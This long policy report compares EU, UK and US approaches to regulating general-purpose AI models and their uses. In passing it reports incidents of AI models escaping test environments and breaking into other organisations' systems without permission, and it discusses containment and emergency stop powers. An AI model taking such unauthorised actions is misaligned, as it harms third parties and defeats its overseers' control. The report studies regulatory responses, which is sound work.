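If a national authority finds that the software firm's tool ranks women too low and suspects that the model is the cause, it cannot act against the developer under the chapter on models. It can ask the AI Office to request the developer's documentation on its behalf, as the European Commission explains, or ask the Commission to use its own powers. Without waiting for the authority, the software firm can report a developer that it believes has withheld required information through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

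If the developer sells the tool itself, the AI Office checks whether the developer built it properly, and the national authority checks whether the employer used it properly. A national authority that suspects the developer has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Both bodies would need much of the same evidence about the same ranking. The arrangement makes sense for a large developer, which would otherwise face up to 27 national supervisors, but it is awkward for the authority nearest to the rejected applicant.

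National authorities still supervise the medical app even if the model's developer made it, because the Omnibus exempts regulated products from the AI Office's sole control. It makes similar exceptions for critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. All these fields already have specialised supervisors.

If a patient asks the developer's general chatbot about a dose instead of using the app, a different regulatory system applies. EU law defines a medical device by the purpose its maker intends, so a general-purpose chatbot probably isn't one. The AI Office can check that the chatbot identifies itself as a machine and that the developer has met its duties for the model. Judging whether the dose is safe requires medical expertise, but no medical regulator is required to do it.

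### The first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models, order them to reduce risks and fine them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

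The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August. They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

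The Commission took a harder tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI case concerns the Hugging Face break-in, and the Anthropic case concerns a model that got into three other organisations' systems without permission. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office formally requested more, according to the Euronews account in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible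 for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name any company.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers cited in Constantin's article think this exempts the tests. But Article 55 supports the Commission's position, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

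The exemption may also fit the unreleased prototype better than OpenAI's other model. That model was Sol, the company's flagship, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Europeans could already use Sol when the test took place, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the model had not reached the market.

Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the lawyers are right, the AI Act, the most elaborate law on models, has roughly the same gap as SB 53 and does not cover the kind of event that best justifies such a law. It also would not cover the coding agent, unless the agent fell within the Commission's interpretation of how the Act applies to internal use.

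Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a parliamentary question, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan puts the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36. Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of public models above the systemic-risk threshold will grow more than fivefold between April 2025 and the end of 2028.

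The Omnibus adds to the AI Office's workload by making it supervise the large developers' own products as well as their models. It requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the budget process. For systems under the AI Office's supervision, the Omnibus also lets the office appoint outside experts and charge companies that break the rules for the full cost of enforcement. The Commission was recruiting more staff in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and a panel of 60 independent scientists advises it. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

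### Few other jurisdictions regulate the model layer

Few other jurisdictions have taken the EU's approach so far. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a frontier developer, reading laws, guidance, strategies and bills as they stood on 30 July 2026. They checked each provision for four things: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions with some way to detect breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no relevant provision, and asked local experts to check the results.

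Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, which suggests broad agreement about what needs governing. Eleven had provisions in all four, but only five had more than one in each. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Many governments had set up bodies to test models, but almost none of those bodies had the power to act on the results.

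The study is a working paper, and its percentages count a sentence in a strategy document and a duty in a statute as one provision each. Its main finding does not depend on this counting method, because a single binding evaluation duty elsewhere would have changed the finding. The sample excludes the United States and China by design, so it cannot show how rare such duties are worldwide.

Other countries may not need to copy the Act if developers follow it everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether developers will. One side argues that they can sell the same model worldwide and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe at little cost. The other side argues that signatories will apply the safety measures in the Code of Practice globally, because the measures apply to the model itself and a separate European version would be expensive. Both sides could be right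 about different duties, since developers can easily provide documentation for downstream firms only in Europe, while better protection of a model's weights benefits everyone.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite as the main sceptic, thinks that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people deploy AI. In his view, the Act's repeated delays and the political risks of confronting American companies show that regulating models from outside doesn't work. Events since July only partly support his argument. The EU postponed the rules on deployment, while enforcement of the rules on models began on schedule. But the AI Office has not yet imposed a large fine, so it is unclear how the US government would respond to one.

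### Whether two layers double the burden

A critic of the Act could argue that if rules on models are as shallow as Wang and colleagues think, and the rules on uses already cover the harm, then the rules on models add cost without much protection. European companies have complained about compliance, and some developers have released products later in Europe than elsewhere, though other EU laws also contributed to those delays. Even the Omnibus describes the burden as "heavier than expected".

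The reasons it gives, however, are the missing standards and the late national authorities, which concern high-risk uses and have little to do with the chapter on models. The duplication it tries to remove is mostly between the AI Act and older product laws. For example, legislators moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into machinery law. They also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, so that it can lift the matching duties.

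The two layers also apply mostly to different companies. The software firm doesn't have to evaluate the model for biological risks, and the developer doesn't have to assess a hiring tool it did not make. A developer that sells its own hiring tool has both sets of duties, but such companies are usually large, and the Omnibus gives them a single supervisor for both.

The EU's best reply is that downstream firms need information that only the developer has. A recital in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives developers a particular responsibility because so many other systems may be built on their models. A developer can document a model once for thousands of customers. Without that documentation, each customer would have to work out the same facts by trial and error, and could not discover some of them, such as what was in the training data. Colorado's legislators came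 to a similar conclusion. Their law is about automated decisions, but it also requires developers to document their products for deployers.

Documentation can replace only some of the downstream firm's work. A general description of a model will not show how it ranks applicants for a particular warehouse job, so the software firm still has to test its own tool. The reply also justifies only the basic duties on models. The additional duties for systemic risk do little to help the software firm, and they depend on the argument that some capabilities are dangerous whoever uses them. A legislature could adopt either set of duties without the other, as California did when it regulated catastrophic risk in SB 53 without requiring developers to inform downstream firms.

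Nobody can yet measure the cost of regulating both models and uses, because the two sets of rules will not be fully in force together until August 2028. Until then, estimates have to rely on companies' forecasts of what they will spend on duties they haven't had to perform.

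## Whether existing sector regulators can handle general-purpose AI

The EU set up a central office for AI models but left medical devices, and some systems used by police forces and banks, to national authorities that often already knew those fields. The United States and the United Kingdom rely much more on existing regulators. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, says Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends relying instead on existing bodies with expertise in their subjects and on industry-led standards.

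A medicines regulator already knows how doctors work and which mistakes kill patients. It also has legal powers, so it can act without waiting for a new statute. It can weigh an AI tool against the care patients would get without it. A tool that misses one tumour in twenty could be dangerous or a great improvement, depending on how many the hospital's radiologists miss. A general AI regulator would have to acquire this knowledge one field at a time.

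Regulators themselves make a version of this case. Mary-Ann Stephenson chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), a transcript of evidence from three British regulators, she stressed that "AI is not one thing". She argued that the government should first fund existing regulators well enough to do their own work and collaborate, and then look for gaps.

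The White House gives few details of how its version would operate. CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the framework is a non-binding list of recommendations that leaves Congress to work out the sector-specific approach. The White House also offers little on frontier risks, asking only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and make plans for any concerns.

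### Medical devices: 1,614 authorisations and no language model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with AI products than almost any other regulator. It authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and only ten in the first ten years, but 253 in 2024, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's public list grew from 1,451 devices to 1,614 in the year to September 2026.

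When the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,247 entries, 1,195 of them (96%) had come through 510(k) clearance. For this clearance, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, usually without running a new clinical trial. This works well if new software does the same job as older software, such as marking a suspected bleed on a brain scan.

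Most of the growth in the FDA's list of AI devices has been in "image-rich diagnostic specialties", according to a study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators can test a task-specific system by holding back some cases with known outcomes, running the system on them and counting its mistakes. Scans with confirmed diagnoses are ideal for this. The FDA's long list is therefore good evidence that a sector regulator can handle task-specific AI, but weak evidence about anything else, including general-purpose AI.

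None of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist. MedTech Dive likewise found no device on the market using generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools spread. The FDA may be keeping out products that are not ready, or companies may be selling their tools in ways that avoid device law. The list doesn't show which explanation is right because it leaves out failed applications. The count also depends partly on what manufacturers disclose. In a 2025 version of the list, the FDA said it was still developing ways to identify devices with language-model functions and encouraged manufacturers to disclose these functions in their public summaries.

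In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a framework that assesses devices by how much their output matters clinically and how independently they act. An app that suggests a dose for a doctor to check would score high on the first criterion and low on the second. If the app ordered the drug itself, it would score high on both, and the FDA would expect more evidence.

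The evidence would come from a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. The manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm the results with clinical evidence. The FDA accepts that this would leave gaps, since it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in Digital Health Insights), just as medical schools don't test students on every case they will meet. The manufacturer would therefore keep monitoring the device after launch and, where necessary, the general-purpose model underneath it. Otherwise the model's developer could release an update that changed the device's advice without the manufacturer noticing.

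This is a serious attempt to adapt an old system to general-purpose models. It partly answers the complaint that such models have no single task to test against, because the FDA would test the device for one intended use, which greatly narrows the problem. But the paper is neither policy nor guidance, as MedTech Dive notes, and the FDA has not yet shown that its exam predicts how a device performs on a ward.

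The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news item from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA not to extend the word "device" to tools outside the legal definition. The Chamber's members include model developers and device manufacturers, who would benefit from a narrow reading. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies held accountable for these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups also have an interest, since the alternative is to hold doctors accountable.

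Some lawyers doubt whether the FDA has authority over a device that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. American states license doctors, so software that does similar work could end up regulated by neither the FDA nor the states.

A patient who asks a general chatbot about a dose, instead of using a medical app, is harder to protect. American law, like EU law, defines a medical device by its intended use. Regulators can consider how a company promotes its product as well as how it labels it, but a developer that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims has a good argument that it doesn't sell a device. The FDA's discussion paper concerns devices, so it barely addresses this case. A health company may therefore face a long review of a careful medical app, even though a general chatbot can answer the same question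 without one.

British regulators have had to deal with the same definition. In February 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on it as part of the AI Airlock, a programme for working out how medical device rules apply to AI. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* (2026) describes intended purpose as a core principle of device regulation.

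### Thirteen British regulators and a missing bill

The UK has tested the sector approach across its whole economy. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply them with the powers they had. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a law firm's 2024 account, quotes the government as ready to legislate if existing safeguards proved inadequate, if it could not count on voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.

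At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Three of them described their positions to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026.

| Regulator | What it can reach | Staff, money and tools | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications and online safety) | Uses of AI within its sectors, including an estimated 150,000 online services | About 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning | Some chatbots and image generators fall outside its remit |
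| Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (data protection) | Personal data anywhere in the supply chain, including model training | New powers to compel witnesses and to require technical reports at the company's expense | It has no veto over new products, and a trained model cannot simply delete a person's data |
| EHRC (equality and human rights) | Discrimination by employers and service providers | A budget of £17.1 million, frozen since 2012 | It has no power to approve products in advance and few resources for investigations |

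These bodies have done useful work under laws that mostly predate general-purpose models. Ofcom was investigating the social network X over its chatbot Grok, including whether X had properly considered people's privacy. The ICO had published guidance on bias in AI and had for five years run a "sandbox" in which companies develop products with its advice. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on for work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Discrimination law covered his case, but Stephenson said the driver could not have afforded to go to court without the commission's help.

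Funding for regulators has been uneven. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills, which would be less than £800,000 each if split equally among thirteen of them. The government later promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its 2025 spending review. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that nobody had discussed this with the EHRC, and that its frozen budget amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. Meanwhile, the commission had taken on extra duties, such as gender pay gap reporting.

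Regulators coordinate mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Ofcom and the ICO both belong to it and also share an office. When Andrew Breeze of Ofcom described its work with the EHRC through the forum, he cited a single project on fairness in AI. A House of Lords committee had earlier called the forum "a small step" and worried that it lacked robust ways to settle conflicts between regulators, according to the IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which followed the hearings, found in September that no single body coordinated AI regulation and called the law "patchy and confused".

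The UK government has also promised an AI bill. In evidence published by Parliament, a witness said that ministers had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. It has still not appeared. The government's May 2026 legislative programme left it out (Lewis Silkin, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026) and instead included powers for sandboxes covering several sectors.

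Pressure for legislation grew in the autumn, when the human rights committee asked for an AI bill and a dedicated regulator. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any mandatory incident reporting or any power to halt a deployment. Two days later, the government answered the human rights committee by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

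On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated to senior MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on safeguards in November 2027 and has set no timetable for a domestic law.

The government has nevertheless sought powers that no sector regulator holds. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October it proposed a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with AI, but the clause suggests that the government doubts existing regulators can manage frontier developers. The UK seems to be keeping the sector approach for uses of AI while slowly looking for a different way to regulate models.

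### American bank and consumer regulators since 2025

Bank supervisors seem to be the sector regulators best prepared for general-purpose AI, because they have decades of experience with statistical models and their examiners can inspect a bank's records. Yet their new guidance on model risk, from April 2026, leaves out generative and agentic AI, and they have so far postponed specific guidance on general-purpose models. They have a respectable reason to wait, since guidance written for single-purpose models would fit general-purpose ones badly, and bad guidance might be worse than a short delay.

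The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed course because its leadership had a different view of what the law should prohibit, not because it lacked expertise. In July 2026 it removed the "effects test" from its credit rules, which made it harder to use those rules against a lending tool that unintentionally disadvantages one group.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, reversed itself even more plainly. Ng praised it for banning fake reviews without targeting the companies whose models can write them. But in September 2024 the FTC accused one such company, Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. Its order barred Rytr from selling a service for writing them. In December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

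The Rytr case shows that an agency can apply an old consumer law to the maker of a tool, then decide a year later that the law should not apply. Such reversals hurt both businesses and the public because neither can predict what the law will require. A new AI agency led by political appointees could reverse itself in the same way, so the risk of reversals is a reason to write clearer statutes more than to change the enforcer.

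### Technical staff

A shortage of expertise is probably the easiest gap to close. Ofcom has roughly 60 AI specialists, more than the 36 people in the unit that evaluates models at the EU's AI Office, although the two bodies may count their staff differently. An existing regulator can evidently recruit specialists when it has the money, which the EHRC has not had. Stephenson said that the EHRC's powers to gather evidence were strong enough to examine the data behind a discriminatory system, but that it lacked the capacity.

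People who favour sector regulators often suggest a shared technical unit, so that thirteen bodies don't have to compete for the same engineers. In the UK, an obvious candidate is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the institute is an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but it is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. As long as a developer cooperates, AISI could explain to Ofcom or the MHRA how the developer's model behaves. AISI's record is good evidence that a government can hire such engineers, but it doesn't show whether their work would improve a medical or equality regulator's decisions. A unit that specialises in security might not help much with a biased hiring tool.

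The ICO's new power to require technical reports is another remedy. It would move the cost to the company under investigation and let the ICO use outside experts. In February it was still coming into force, so there was no record to judge it by.

### Uses that nobody supervises

When the committee asked whether any AI harm fell outside all the regulators' remits, Breeze replied that nothing came to mind immediately, because the other two regulators cover the whole economy. He then described chatbots and image generators that did not fit squarely within online safety law. He also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he knew of no British body that regulates misinformation which is legal and not harmful to children. Parliament chose not to regulate such content.

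Other gaps have historical causes. Stephenson contrasted healthcare, which she considers well regulated, with social security. The tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to find parents wrongly claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but 63% of the people it identified had not permanently left. Some had come back across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, and the data did not record their return. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the same inquiry that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", Computer Weekly reported.

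The usual remedy is to find each gap and widen an existing regulator's remit to fill it. A Commons committee welcomed the government's plan for such a review before the 2024 election, according to Gilbert + Tobin. This method is sensible because a chatbot used by children has much in common with the services Ofcom already supervises. But the evidence suggests that general-purpose models acquire new uses much faster than the government responds. Stephenson noted that live facial recognition was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it.

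### One fault in many sectors

Suppose a medical app, a hiring tool and a bank's assistant all use the same model, and the developer releases an update that invents facts slightly more often. The app starts to suggest a few wrong doses, the hiring tool credits some applicants with qualifications they lack, and the bank's assistant misstates the terms of a loan. Each regulator receives a handful of complaints about a product in its own field, and nobody adds them together, so each might reasonably blame the firm that built the product.

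The FDA's idea of monitoring the underlying model would catch some of this, but every device manufacturer would have to monitor the same model separately. The bank and the employer would benefit only if the FDA passed the finding on. A forum such as the DRCF could collect reports from all its members, and advocates of the sector approach want to strengthen such forums. So far there is more evidence that regulators talk regularly than that they detect problems together. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the question of a coordinating body was "a very live debate", without saying whether he wanted one. He said that if such a body existed, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise.

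A shared system would need a common way of recording which model a product uses, which regulators now lack, and a duty on firms to report serious faults, which exists only in some sectors. Without the common record, a regulator reading a report about a medical app might not discover that a bank's assistant runs on the same model.

### Power over the developer

The ICO is a partial exception to the complaint that sector regulators cannot reach the companies that train models. Its authority covers personal data at every stage, so it can question a developer about whether personal data was used lawfully in training. But William Malcolm of the ICO conceded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that questions about foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) remained open. The ICO has no general authority over whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or can break into computers.

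Ofcom's powers over AI cover its deployment and use, and the FDA works mainly through the device manufacturer. The FDA's discussion paper considers using a file on the underlying model in premarket review. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), submitting the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show independently that its own device is safe and effective.

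Supporters of the sector approach can reply that regulating deployers also puts pressure on developers. If the FDA refuses to clear an app until the health company explains how the model was tested, the company will demand that information from the developer, and a developer that wants medical customers will supply it. This is plausible for large buyers, but a small health company has little leverage over a developer with thousands of other customers. No generative AI device has yet been authorised, so there is no example to show whether the pressure works. The Joint Committee on Human Rights saw the opposite in Britain, where developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers with fewer resources.

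Colorado and the EU dealt with the problem by requiring developers to document their products for the firms that build on or deploy them. A modest law like this would make the sector approach work better, because sector regulators can use the documents once a legislature has made them compulsory. It wouldn't require a new regulator, but someone would have to enforce it.

Documentation doesn't help with the coding agent that a developer uses only internally. No customer can demand the documents, the FDA and Ofcom have no product to examine, and the activity doesn't belong to any sector. The developer is subject to data protection and workplace law like any company, but neither was written to stop an agent from escaping a test environment. Even if existing regulators had more money and better engineers, the company that built the agent would still be the one supervising it.

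## What a new AI regulator would do, and the case against one

No sector regulator oversees a developer's in-house coding agent. The main American proposals for a new AI regulator would try to close that gap by making one federal office responsible for the most capable models. They differ mainly in what the office could forbid and who would do the testing.

### From Sam Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

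In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's review of drugs. People came to call this "an FDA for AI". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked the senators to regulate uses of AI instead.

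A drug company can't sell a new drug until it proves to the FDA that the drug is safe and effective for a stated purpose. Licensing AI models would put the same burden of proof on developers. But a general-purpose model has no stated purpose, so the regulator couldn't weigh its dangers against its benefits to a particular group, as the FDA does with patients. It would have to decide whether the model was too dangerous to release to anyone.

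In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against extreme national security risks, as MeriTalk reported. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have required developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before using them in interstate or foreign commerce. Congress would also have received a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan could have recommended licensing or a new agency, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence.

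A June 2026 discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have established CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, in law. CAISI's tasks would have included writing voluntary guidelines and standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would give a new official in the department broadly the same responsibilities that the draft gave CAISI's director, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong commentary. Obernolte and Trahan had been negotiating for months, so the break-in can't have been the original reason for the bill. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong commentary, notes that the deadline for reporting incidents shrank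 from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the bill.

Other proposals followed in September. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

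### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

By early December, Congress had three detailed proposals for regulating frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), written for Transformer, an AI newsletter that openly favours strong legislation. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

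| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised in November | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model needs before release | No federal approval | Federal approval | To meet federal safety standards |

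**The FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding, and its July version gives the most detail on how the regulator would work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make the rules, register developers, receive incident reports, and license private verifiers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. That is a tight schedule, because an agency has to publish a draft of such rules and consider public comments.

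Duties would increase with a developer's size. Large developers would have to publish a framework, pay an independent auditor to check every year that they follow it, and publish a report before deploying a new model, according to BillTrack50's summary. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk. The verifier requirement addresses a weakness in California's SB 53, under which a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. A verifier could find a vague promise inadequate, even where an auditor might only be able to confirm that the company kept it.

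A company's size depends on both its revenue and its spending on AI. The text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts costs that a company has paid or incurred for AI development, whether it expenses them immediately or spreads them over several years. The definition seems to count chips when the company buys them, which would settle one of the accounting problems with a spending threshold, but it has no rule for dividing the salary of an engineer who also works on something else.

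The July bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than SB 53's. It includes unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that three of its four triggers require no harm. OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that it was in control of models that left a test environment and broke into another company. Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

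The revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could demand a good plan, and the government could stop a model in an emergency, but otherwise the developer would decide how safe its model had to be. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the July version for this restraint. The think tank wants the Commerce Department to rely on specialists outside government and intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent.

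The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act instead licenses the verifier, which is a much weaker form of control. Schiff promised oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development" in the press release that Targeted News Service carried.

If the regulator does nothing, a model that nobody has examined stays off the market under licensing, but reaches the public if the government can only issue emergency orders. Licensing is therefore safer if officials are likely to overlook a dangerous model, and more burdensome if they are likely to delay harmless ones. The regulator's workload could be considerable. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning's forecast implies 14 to 16 licensing decisions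 a year, before counting modified versions.

Approval before release would do little about a coding agent that the developer never releases. For AI companies' internal work, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies and a law requiring every company to accept them.

**The SAFE AI Act** deals with internal use most directly. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they are deployed, whether internally or externally. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and how many resources go into developing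 them, and require human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

The sponsors describe the bill in milder terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Jacobs promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, says companies should show that they have "done their homework" before their models are widely used.

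The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in January 2027, the evaluators might not start work until July 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would have few of the tests that might show when to do so.

### ARI's division of the work

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose trigger for regulation combines compute and spending, has also proposed how to divide the work among government, developers and verifiers. ARI holds that a company should not write the safety standard that others use to judge it. In September, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) also called for models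 to be examined before both internal and external deployment.

Suppose a developer wants to let a new coding agent work on its own servers. The government would decide what counts as adequate containment, and the developer would build it, test the agent and keep the results. An independent evaluator would check this work before the agent started. If the agent escaped anyway, the government could order the developer to stop it. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would limit such emergency orders to 72 hours.

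In the Hugging Face case, a 72-hour order issued on 27 June, when OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, would have expired on 30 June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In three days, officials could stop a test that was going wrong, but they would need much longer to find out why. They would also need some other legal power to keep the model switched off while they investigated.

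The time limit also works only if somebody tells the government immediately. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident could legally wait three days after the danger began. An emergency power therefore needs either a much faster channel for urgent warnings or an official stationed at the developer's offices.

### What the executive branch does without a new law

The Trump administration already influences which models developers release, mostly without a statute written for the purpose. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Obernolte and Trahan, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). Sanders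 complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (*Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, California Insider).

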